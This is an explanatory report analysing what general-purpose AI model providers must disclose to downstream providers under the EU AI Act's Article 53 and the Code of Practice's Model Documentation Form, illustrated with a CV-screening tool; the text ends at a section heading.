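# What providers of general-purpose AI models must tell downstream users under the EU Code of Practice, and how this relates to systemic-risk reporting

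## The parties, the rules and the four things to be judged

The Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, the finished applications that people use, and its strictest requirements apply to systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring or medical care. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Mistral AI train and that many other organisations use to build products. Those organisations can test a model, but they usually cannot inspect how the maker trained it, and they depend on the maker for much other information. Since August 2025 the Act has required makers to give them a minimum of information, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers a standard way to do this.

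### From the model to the job applicant

Recruitment software illustrates how the parties are related. An AI company trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software company builds a CV-screening tool on that model. An employer buys the tool and uses it to rank job applicants, and the ranking can affect who gets an interview.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) analyses a chain of this kind and splits the work into five stages. The software parses the free text of the CV and the job description into structured fields, encodes those fields as lists of numbers that a computer can compare, scores each applicant against the job, and draws up a shortlist. A human recruiter makes the final decision. Some designs use a single prompt to have a language model carry out several of these stages, and a weakness in the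 model then directly affects an applicant's rank.

The Act's definitions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces as amended in 2026, give most of these parties a role. The language model is a general-purpose AI model because it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and others can build it into many different systems. The CV-screening tool built on it is an AI system, which infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The AI company is the model provider because it develops the model and places it on the EU market. The software company is a downstream provider because it provides an AI system that integrates an AI model. (The term also covers a company that builds on its own model, but then the information can stay within the company.) The employer is the deployer because it uses the system under its own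 authority in a professional setting. The applicant is an affected person, who may ask the employer under Article 86 to explain the decision.

CV screening is also a high-risk use. Point 4(a) of Annex III to the Act covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example. A high-risk AI system must meet Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which cover matters such as data governance, human oversight and accuracy. Punzi and colleagues turned those articles and the related documentation annex into a checklist for recruitment tools, with 94 items and 488 guiding questions. The software company is responsible for meeting all of these requirements, including those where compliance depends on a model that somebody else trained.

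The systemic-risk label applies to a model, whatever anyone builds on it. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model gets this label if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A CV-screening tool built on a small model is therefore a high-risk system even though the model isn't a systemic-risk one, and a recipe app may run on a systemic-risk model without being a high-risk system. Providers of systemic-risk models must submit additional reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

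An organisation's role depends on what it does with the model. If the employer's own developers connect a language model to its applicant database, the employer puts a system into service for its own use, which makes it a downstream provider as well as a deployer. Punzi and colleagues give the example of a bank whose human resources department uses a tool the bank built itself. A hospital is only a deployer if it buys a finished transcription tool, but it is also a downstream provider if it builds one on a model it accesses through an API.

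### Who owes information to whom

Article 53 requires the model provider to give information to those who integrate the model into their systems. The AI company must therefore give the software company the information listed in Annex XII. It does not have to give the employer that documentation, only what it must publish for everyone, such as a summary of the training content. A deployer that only uses a finished system gets its information from that system's provider, mainly through the instructions for use, which the Act defines as information on the system's intended purpose and proper use.

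The Commission's complaint procedures follow the same distinction. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that, under Article 89(2), a downstream provider may complain that a model provider has infringed Articles 53 to 55. The general form for everybody else, the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, excludes complaints about those articles. An employer who suspects that the AI company withheld something can raise it with the software company, but neither form lets the employer itself complain about the AI company.

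So the employer learns about the model only through the software company. Punzi and colleagues argue that a downstream provider who lacks technical information cannot give the deployer enough for meaningful oversight, and that the deployer then has little to tell the applicant. They base this on a reading of the law and of one model pipeline, and have not yet tested it with companies that run such tools. Their argument is a good reason to expect gaps, but it does not show how large they are.

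The roles are somewhat less clear with general chatbots. If the recruiters paste CVs into a chatbot and ask it to rank them, instead of buying a screening tool, the employer is using a finished system for a high-risk purpose that the chatbot's provider may never have intended. Article 25 can then turn the employer into the provider of a high-risk system. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, specifies that the original provider must then supply technical documentation, details of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, which any provider can do with a sentence in its terms of use.

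### Quality, performance, equity and utility

The software company and the employer need to know about the model's quality, performance, equity and utility. Quality is how sound the data, development and version control behind the model are. For the software company, this includes whether the model provider may replace the model without changing its name. The checklist by Punzi and colleagues includes a question about errors that begin with a third party's update or outage. Performance is how accurately, reliably and robustly the model does a stated task when measured, for instance how often it extracts the right employment dates from a two-column CV. Equity is whether errors and treatment differ between groups of people or between languages, for instance whether a Polish CV scores lower than an English one with the same content. Utility is whether using the model in a given setting brings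 a net benefit after accounting for errors, checking and cost.

A good answer to one question does not guarantee a good answer to the next. A model can make few parsing errors overall but make most of them on CVs in one language. A tool can rank accurately and evenly but save no time if recruiters still read every application.

These are working categories. The Act has no test made up of the four terms, and the European Commission's *Article 3* defines only one of them. Point 18 defines the performance of an AI system as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". The definition applies to systems, and a general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose to measure it against, so a benchmark score from the AI company is not yet evidence of performance in the statutory sense. The software company has to establish performance for CV screening. The intended purpose is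 whatever the system's provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If the software company sells a tool for ranking applicants by their fit with a job description, the tool performs if it ranks them that way, whether or not the top-ranked applicants turn out to be good hires.

For high-risk systems, three of the categories have partial counterparts in the Act. Article 10 covers data and requires providers to look for bias, which relates to quality and equity, and Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness. Utility has no counterpart, because nothing in Articles 9 to 15 requires a system to be worth its cost, so buyers have to judge that themselves.

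### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act left the details of model providers' duties to a code of practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), and the Commission received the final version on 10 July 2025. The code has three chapters. The Transparency and Copyright chapters are for all model providers, and the Transparency chapter contains the Model Documentation Form. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models.

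The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have judged it adequate. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show compliance by adhering to the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than by other routes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

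Adherence to the Code is still not conclusive proof of compliance. In EU product law, a product that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat it as lawful until someone shows that it is not. According to Recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve the Code by an implementing act, which is a binding decision, on the ground that the Code's legal effect was too limited to need one. The AI Office may therefore find a signatory in breach of Article 53 even if the signatory has filled in every field of the form.

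Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) put the first group of signatories at 26 companies. An earlier version of the European Commission's page listed 28, and the current one lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The eight companies no longer listed, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, are not major model developers, so their removal matters little to downstream providers. Some older gaps matter more. Meta declined to sign, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

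Article 53 sets a legal minimum for what model providers must share, whether or not they have signed the Code. A software company that builds on a model from Meta, which has not signed, has the same claim to information as one that builds on a model from Google, which has, though Meta may not provide it in the Code's format. Punzi and colleagues conclude that providers have broad discretion over what they share because the Code is voluntary, but this is true only of information beyond the legal minimum.

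### The dates, and what the postponement means for deployers

The rules for models and the rules for high-risk systems apply from different dates. The dates below follow the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* and the 2026 amendment.

| Date | What begins or falls due |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Model providers' duties apply to newly released general-purpose AI models |
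| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

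The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the Office.

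The high-risk rules for recruitment were also due to apply from August 2026, but the EU legislature postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that the delay does not affect the duties of model providers. The AI company must therefore already inform the software company, but the software company's duty under Article 13 to give the employer instructions for use does not begin until December 2027. For a hospital with an AI-based medical device, that duty begins in August 2028. Article 25(4), which is also postponed, requires a written agreement on information and technical access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, and now names AI models among the things supplied. Until these dates, a deployer has to get its information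 by contract, and it has the most leverage before it signs.

Some deployers will wait longer because, under the amended Article 111(2), a high-risk system that reached the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. The date that matters is that of the first unit sold, so an employer that buys a 2026 screening tool in 2028 may still have no right to the Act's instructions for use. The amendment does not settle whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change. Where the model does the parsing, scoring and shortlisting, replacing it very probably counts, but a routine update of the same model is a less obvious case.

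Public bodies have a particular reason to ask suppliers for information early, because Article 27 requires certain deployers, including public bodies, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this obligation applies from 2 December 2027 and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027. A public employer that wants to start using a new screening tool in December 2027 will need its supplier's information well before the Act requires the supplier to provide it.

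## What Article 53 requires providers to tell downstream providers

The software company can claim information about the model under Article 53(1)(b). The provision also covers companies that only "intend to integrate" a model into their AI systems, so a software company still choosing between two models for its CV-screening tool can already ask both providers for their documentation. Each provider must keep that documentation up to date.

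The current text (as of 27 July 2026, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 53*) sets two requirements for this documentation. It must give system providers a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII. Both requirements are subject to a reservation for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, so a model provider could try to invoke the reservation to withhold even an item that Annex XII lists by name, such as the number of parameters.

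The duty covers only general-purpose AI models. The indicative criterion in the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations and can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A model that meets this criterion is still excluded if it can competently do only a narrow set of tasks. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations solely to transcribe speech. A hospital building a dictation tool would be entitled to Article 53 documentation if it used a general language model, but not if it used this transcription model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

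### Annex XII, item by item

The table below lists the eleven items in the European Commission's *Annex XII* and marks which also appear in Section 1 of Annex XI, the corresponding list for authorities (as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*). The last column gives an example of what the maker of a CV-screening tool could learn from each item.

| Item in Annex XII | Also in Annex XI, Section 1? | What the maker of a CV-screening tool could learn |
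|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable types of AI system | Yes | Whether the provider had document analysis or hiring in mind |
| Acceptable use policies | Yes | Whether the provider prohibits or restricts use in hiring |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Yes | How old the model is, and whether it comes by API or download |
| Interaction with outside hardware or software | No | How the model can connect to an applicant database |
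| Versions of relevant software | No | Which software libraries the tool has to use |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Roughly how much computing power the model needs |
| Modality and format of inputs and outputs | Yes | Whether the model can read a scanned CV as an image |
| Licence | Yes | Whether the company may modify the model or resell access |
| Technical means for integration | Yes | Which instructions, infrastructure and tools it needs |
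| Maximum size of inputs and outputs | No | Whether a long CV and a job description fit into one request |
| Data used for training, testing and validation | Yes, in more detail | What kind of text the provider used, where it came from and how the provider filtered it |

Most of this information helps an engineer connect the model and a lawyer check the terms, but it is of little use for judging how well the model reads CVs. Annex XII does not list evaluation results or bias among its items. Its item on data covers test data, but a provider could describe its test sets without giving the scores.

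The item on software versions in Annex XII covers software related to the model's use, such as a library, but not the version of the model itself. Annex XII also has no item for a history of changes to the model. The duty to keep documentation up to date partly makes up for this. In the European Commission's view, everything a provider does to a model after its large pre-training run starts is part of the same model's lifecycle, and the documentation must stay current throughout. An AI company that retrains its model and keeps the old name must therefore revise the documentation. But Article 53 does not expressly require the AI company to alert the software company, which may have to check for revisions itself.

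### What the authorities can see

Under Article 53(1)(a), a model provider must also keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Section 1 of Annex XI sets the minimum content. It includes most of the items in the table, plus the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for. It also requires more detail on data: the number of data points and their main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it tried to detect unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The documentation must also cover the computing resources used for training, the training time and the model's energy consumption. A provider may scale this documentation to the size and risk profile of its model. Annex XII contains no such allowance, so a small provider must give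 downstream companies the same items as a large one.

The three items marked "No" in the table are in Annex XII but not in Section 1 of Annex XI. Punzi and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the Annex XII list as a strict subset of the Annex XI list, which would mean that downstream providers receive only part of what the authorities receive. Hardware interaction and software versions could be read as part of the "technical means" for integration, which both lists include. But Annex XII lists them separately, and the maximum size of inputs is hard to fit under that heading.

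The error does little to weaken their wider argument. The three extra items help a company connect the model to its own software. The reasons for design choices and the methods for detecting bias, which would help it judge the model, are only in the authorities' list.

Section 1 of Annex XI does not list evaluation results either (Section 2 does, but only for systemic-risk models). Article 53(1)(a) itself requires the technical documentation to include the testing process and "the results of its evaluation". Every model provider without an exemption should therefore have some results on file, but it is an open question whether it must show them to the companies that build on its model.

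### Whether providers must pass on evaluation results

The case for disclosure begins with the words "at a minimum" in Article 53 and "at least" in Annex XII. A provider has to satisfy both the functional test and the list. If the list were always sufficient, the functional test would have no effect, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a provision redundant. The functional test also requires a good understanding of the model's limitations, but Annex XII has no item for them. A provider that supplies only the eleven items may have told the software company that the model accepts PDF files without telling it that the model often misreads dates in two-column CVs.

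The reference to the recipient's obligations supports the same conclusion, because the model provider's own test results are relevant to the duties on bias, accuracy and robustness that the maker of a high-risk system has under Articles 10 and 15. These duties do not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027, but that is a weak reason to withhold the results from a company designing a product that it will still be selling in 2028. The other half of the functional test, the requirement of a good understanding, applies now, whether or not the system is high-risk.

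The case against disclosure rests on how Article 53(1) treats evaluation results. Point (a) expressly requires them for the authorities, but the next point, on downstream providers, does not mention them, so one can infer that the legislature omitted them deliberately. Recital 101, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's aims, adds some support. It calls for "proportionate transparency measures" and for annexes that set out a "minimal set of elements", and says that the Commission should be able to amend the annexes as technology develops. A provider can therefore argue that if downstream companies ought to receive evaluation results, the Commission should add them to Annex XII.

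The software company has to test its own product anyway, but it tests for the failures it thinks of, and the model provider may already know of others. A provider is therefore only partly right if it also argues that the company does not need its results because the company can test the model on CVs itself. The provider's knowledge matters more where the product is an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that agents widen the existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. They describe Anthropic's experiments with an agent that ran a vending machine, which managed some tasks competently and failed unpredictably at others. A short trial before launch could easily miss such failures.

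Test questions, internal testing methods and details of the training data may well be secret and valuable, so providers have a plausible case for withholding them as trade secrets. That case is weaker for a score on a standard benchmark, which companies often publish when they launch a model, or for the bare fact that accuracy drops in a certain language. EU trade-secret law permits disclosure where EU law requires it, but this does not settle whether providers must disclose secrets, because Article 53(1)(b) itself leaves trade-secret protection intact. Article 53(7) applies the Act's confidentiality rules to any information obtained under Article 53, "including trade secrets", which suggests that the legislature expected some secrets to be shared. Those rules are mainly about authorities, so a provider that shares secrets with a customer will want a confidentiality agreement as well.

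In *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, Veale and Quintais (2025) find many unclear and contradictory passages in the rules for model providers. They also find significant omissions and misstatements in the Code of Practice, some of which may create a compliance risk for companies that rely on it. Their analysis covers copyright as well as transparency, so these findings are not specifically about evaluation results. They still give reason to doubt that supplying the standard items is enough to ensure compliance.

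In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most consequential provisions in this part of the Act allow more than one reasonable interpretation. The scholarly commentary therefore sets out the strongest arguments on each side, and its contributors say when they favour one.

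On balance, the text supports a limited duty to disclose. The omission from Annex XII is a good argument that downstream companies have no automatic right to the full evaluation file, but it does little to justify withholding a result they need to understand what the model can do. If the AI company's tests show that the model extracts employment dates much less reliably from Polish text than from English, it should tell the software company, which it can do without handing over the test set. The text gives much less support for a duty to run new tests. If the AI company has never tested the model in Polish, the software company can reasonably expect to be told that, but it will probably have to do the testing itself.

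### Obligations under equality and medical-device law

Companies that build on a model also have obligations under other laws. According to recital 101, in the European Commission's text, downstream providers need to understand models to fulfil their obligations under "this or other regulations", but Article 53(1)(b) mentions only obligations under the Act. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override its wording.

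Some readers nevertheless take the broader view. Punzi and colleagues interpret Article 53 using the recital, which they read as covering other applicable legal rules. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, describes the documentation as a way for downstream companies to meet their own regulatory obligations, without limiting these to the Act. But the Commission's guidelines mention only obligations under the Act when they explain why downstream providers need to understand a model, so a company would be unwise to rely on the broader reading.

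If a rejected applicant sues for discrimination, the employer will ask the software company for evidence of how the screening tool treats different groups. The employer needs this evidence under national equality laws that implement EU directives, whereas even the recital, read strictly, covers only regulations. The software company therefore cannot base an Article 53 request on the lawsuit alone. This limit matters less for a recruitment tool, because the software company needs information on bias for Article 10 anyway, and the functional test covers that need.

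The gap is wider for systems that are not high-risk, because Article 10 does not apply to them. A shop's customer-service chatbot, for example, may give worse answers in Turkish than in German, which can raise questions of equality law. The company that built the chatbot can still argue that a known difference between languages is a limitation of the model, and that it needs to know about this difference to have a good understanding of the model.

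Medical devices come under a separate EU regulation, so they fit the recital's wording but not the article's. If the device is also a high-risk AI system, its manufacturer can rely on Article 15 to ask for information on accuracy and robustness. Article 53 does not clearly cover information that only the medical-device rules require, such as information for the clinical evaluation, so the manufacturer should secure that by contract.

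### Open-source models

Article 53(2) exempts some open-source models from both documentation duties. To qualify, a model's licence must allow anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the provider must publish the model's parameters, including its weights (the numbers the model learned in training), along with information on its architecture and use. The exemption does not apply to systemic-risk models. A software company may therefore be entitled to all the Annex XII information if it builds on one of the most capable open models, but to none of it if it builds on a smaller one.

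Many models that developers call open do not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission's guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research or non-commercial purposes, prohibit redistribution, or require an additional licence above a certain number of users. A licence may require users to credit the developer, and it may place proportionate restrictions on uses that would pose a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. The provider must not charge for the model, directly or indirectly. If it offers the model only on its own website and charges for access or shows advertisements there, the exemption does not apply. The provider can sell optional support without losing the exemption.

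Providers of exempt models must still publish information on use. According to the Commission's guidelines, this must cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means for integrating it. Annex XII does not list limitations among the information other providers must supply. A provider that releases the weights without describing the model's limitations does not qualify for the exemption and must supply the full documentation.

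The weights also let a company run its own tests and keep a fixed copy of the model, so that nobody can change it without notice. They reveal little about the training data, so exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A software company that builds a high-risk tool on an exempt model must meet the same requirements as its competitors but is legally entitled to less information.

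### Companies that modify a model

A software company may also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on the company's own data, such as past CVs. The Act does not specify when this makes the company the provider of a new model. The European Commission considers that it does only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is further training that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

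Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below this threshold. Training computation is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so for a given model, a third of the computation means about a third of the original data. If the AI company trained its model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), the software company would need about 5 trillion to reach the threshold. One million CVs of a thousand tokens each amount to one billion tokens, or one five-thousandth of that.

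To apply the threshold, the software company has to know how much computation the original training took. That figure is in Annex XI but not Annex XII, so the company may have no right to it. If the company cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 for any other. This fallback threshold can be much stricter. For a model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations and not classed as a systemic-risk model, the ordinary threshold would be 2 × 10^24, or 60 times the fallback.

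A company that does cross the threshold has to document only its modification, including any new training data. Its copyright policy and public summary also cover only the data it added. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes the modified one is too, and the company must then notify the Commission and meet the additional duties for such models.

Modifications below the threshold can go undocumented. Suppose a specialist firm fine-tunes a language model on CVs and sells the result to the software company. In the Commission's view, the specialist is not a model provider, so it owes no Article 53 documentation for its changes. The AI company must document its original model, but that model may behave differently from the one the software company bought. Veale and Quintais see loopholes in several areas, including fine-tuning along the value chain. The result may be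 different if the specialist fine-tunes through the AI company's API. Under the guidelines, who has modified the model is then assessed case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

A company can become a model's provider even without modifying the model. If a developer releases a model outside the EU and clearly rules out its use on the EU market, and a software company builds that model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the Commission regards the software company as the model's provider. The software company must then document the model's training, but it has no claim under Article 53 to get that information from the developer.

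## The Code's documentation form and the procedure for further requests

The Transparency chapter of the Code of Practice sets out three measures for the providers that have signed it. These specify how quickly a model provider must answer a downstream company's questions and how long it must keep outdated documentation, neither of which Article 53 specifies. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani) also provides a Model Documentation Form, which it describes as a single place for the information that Article 53(1)(a) and (b) and the two annexes require. The form covers less for a downstream company than that description suggests, which makes the procedure for requesting more information important.

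### From release to archive

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must document at least everything in the form by the time it places a model on the market. It may use another format, so a software company comparing two models may get a completed form from one provider and a set of web pages from the other. The signatory must update the documentation whenever relevant information changes, including when it releases an updated version of the model. The form has fields for the date of the last update and a document version number, which the software company can check against its own copy.

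The signatory keeps previous versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release. Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had counted the ten years from the model's withdrawal from the market. For a model released in 2026 and withdrawn in 2031, the period now ends in 2036 instead of 2041. Downstream companies have no express claim to the old versions, because signatories promise them only the most up-to-date one under Measure 1.2. A software company that may later have to show what it knew about a model when it designed its tool should therefore save every version it receives.

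Measure 1.3 requires signatories to control the documentation for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended alterations. It encourages them to follow established protocols and technical standards but does not name any. Because the measure applies only to the documentation, accurate documentation of a poorly trained model would satisfy it. It also does not require anyone outside the company to check the documentation's accuracy.

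Measure 1.2 requires signatories to publish contact details when they release a model, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request information. According to the form, providers should make the downstream items available "proactively". That is easy with existing customers, but a provider cannot know every company that is still choosing a model, so those companies will often have to request the items through the published contact details.

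The AI Office receives documentation only on request. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only items strictly necessary for the AI Office's tasks or those of a national authority. National authorities make their requests through the AI Office, in particular when assessing a high-risk system built on another company's model. An authority examining the CV-screening tool could therefore read the AI company's account of its measures against bias, even though the tool's maker has never seen it. The authority would have to keep it confidential.

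### Who receives each item

The table lists every named item in the fillable *Model Documentation Form* and its recipients.

| Item | Downstream providers | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal name | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model name and public versions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence of authenticity | No | Yes | Yes |
| First release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU release date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
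| Models from which the provider built this one | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design of the model, with reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| Input types | Yes, with maximum size | Yes, with maximum size | Types only |
| Output types | Yes, with maximum size | Types only | Types only |
| Number of parameters | Range | Two significant figures | Range |
| Distribution channels | Those open to downstream providers | All in the EU | All in the EU |
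| Licence | Type, and any extra assets such as code | Link, and any extra assets | Link |
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suitable or unsuitable types of AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical means for integration | Yes | No | No |
| Required hardware | Yes | No | No |
| Required software | Yes | No | No |
| Stages, methods and aims of training | No | Yes | Yes |
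| Reasons for key training choices | No | Yes | Yes |
| Type of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Provenance of data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the provider obtained and selected data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Number of data points | No | Two significant figures | One significant figure |
| Scope and main characteristics of data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Data curation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable sources | No | Yes | Yes |
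| Measures to detect biases | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training time | No | In days | Range |
| Computation used for training | No | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Method of measuring that computation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy used for training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method of measuring that energy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Computation used to run the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Method of measuring that computation | No | Yes | Yes |

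The form has 36 named items, and downstream providers receive 20 of them at least in part. Some items have several lines, each with its own recipients, and downstream providers receive 23 lines in total. Both counts exclude a row of crosses below the architecture item that has no text beside it. Of the 20 items, 17 identify the model, describe its basic properties or cover its distribution and use, and the other three are about data.

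Downstream providers get only one of eight ranges for the number of parameters, and some of the ranges are wide. For example, models with 110 billion and 490 billion parameters both fall in the range from 100 to 500 billion. This imprecision matters little for judging how well a model reads CVs, and a company that downloads the weights can count the parameters itself. It matters more to a company that fine-tunes a model through an API and wants to estimate the original training computation from the number of parameters and the amount of training data. With the range above, the company would know the number of parameters only to within a factor of five, and the form does not give it the amount of data.

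Annex XII lists the "number of parameters", and a range is not a number in the ordinary sense. A company that needs the exact figure can therefore argue that, trade secrets aside, the Act entitles it to more than the form provides. Annex XI also requires providers to include the technical means for integration in their documentation for the authorities, but the form marks this item for downstream providers only.

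### What the form withholds

The form reserves more explanatory material for the authorities than it gives to downstream providers, judging by the recommended lengths of its text fields. The fields that go to downstream providers add up to about 1,120 words. Of these, 800 are about intended uses, suitable systems and technical requirements, 300 are about data curation and 20 are about the architecture. The fields reserved for the authorities add up to about 1,900 words, nearly all on how the provider designed and trained the model and handled its data.

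The provider tells the authorities the main stages of training, what it designed the model to optimise for, and why it made its key choices. The form's example is a model that first learns to predict the next word and is then trained further on human preferences. A software company could use such a description to choose what to test. For example, if the further training rewarded helpful answers, the company could check whether the model invents a missing employment date instead of leaving the field blank.

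The field for the scope and main characteristics of the data would be even more useful, because there the provider describes the domains, regions and languages that its training, testing and validation data cover. Downstream providers instead see which boxes the provider ticked for type and provenance, such as "text" and "web crawling". Almost any large language model could have those two ticks, and downstream providers cannot tell from them whether the provider used much Polish text. The curation field may be more informative, because it covers filtering and techniques such as back-translation, in which a provider translates text into another language and back to create more examples.

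Downstream providers also do not receive the descriptions of how the model provider looked for unsuitable data sources and identifiable biases, although a hiring tool's maker has particular reason to want the information on biases. The public summary of training content may fill some of the gaps on data. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), the AI Office published the template for this summary on 24 July 2025, and model providers must use it to meet their legal duty.

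The form has no field for evaluation results. Article 53(1)(a) expressly requires these results in the documentation for the authorities, so a provider that completes every field has still not met that requirement. The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers evaluations, but only for systemic-risk models. For other models, the words "at least" in Measure 1.1 allow the provider to add evaluation results but do not require this.

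The form has no field for known limitations either, although CADE's *EU Releases Third Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported that all model providers would have to document capabilities and limitations. The third draft included a field on evaluation results and on how the provider identified limitations, but only for systemic-risk models. In the final form, the closest substitutes are the fields on uses and types of system. A provider may state there that its model should not be built into recruitment software, but it does not have to explain what problems that use would cause.

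Even this warning is optional, because in each of the two fields the provider can list either what the model is for or what it is not for. A provider could complete both fields by entering "data analysis" and "decision support systems", without mentioning recruitment.

### Requests for further information

Downstream providers can obtain information on a model's limitations through the second part of Measure 1.2. A signatory must provide additional information on request if the downstream provider needs it to understand the capabilities and limitations relevant to integrating the model into its system, and to comply with the downstream provider's own obligations under the Act. The signatory must answer within a reasonable time and no later than 14 days after receiving the request, "save for exceptional circumstances", which the Code does not define. The signatory may still protect trade secrets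 and confidential business information.

Suppose the software company asks the AI company on 1 March how accurately the model extracted employment dates from Polish and English documents in the AI company's tests. The question concerns a limitation relevant to the CV-screening tool, and the form does not contain the answer. Unless the figures are public or the AI company has good grounds to keep them secret, it should answer by 15 March, even if only to say that it has never run such a test.

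A company can probably request information that serves only one of the two purposes, because the measure implements Article 53(1)(b), under which the documentation has to serve each purpose. A provider might dispute this by arguing that the word "and" between the purposes means the information must serve both. On that weaker reading, a company whose product has no relevant obligations under the Act could not request any information.

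A company can also request an item that the form reserves for the authorities. The form determines what a provider must supply without being asked, while Measure 1.2 bases requests for additional information on need and does not limit them to particular fields. The provider could object that the legislature deliberately put some items only in Annex XI. This objection is reasonable for the exact energy consumption, which a CV-screening company hardly needs. It is much less convincing for the languages in the training data, which can help explain why a model performs worse on some CVs. The provider also has this information ready because it has already had to describe the languages for the authorities.

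The procedure's main weakness is that the downstream company has to know what to ask. If the AI company has found that its model often misreads two-column documents, but the software company never asks about page layout, the 14-day period never begins. Article 53 requires the documentation to give a good understanding of the model's limitations whether or not anyone asks, so the AI company should not rely on the lack of a request. The software company can reduce the risk by first asking a broad question, such as which known limitations affect how the model extracts information from documents, and then following up on the answer.

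A company choosing a model can wait two weeks for an answer, but that is a long time for a company whose tool has started to rank applicants wrongly. The deadline is in the Code but not the Act, so a company building on a model from Meta or xAI, neither of which has signed this chapter, has no fixed date for an answer. The measures also do not apply to models that qualify for the open-source exemption.

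### How the downstream items changed between drafts

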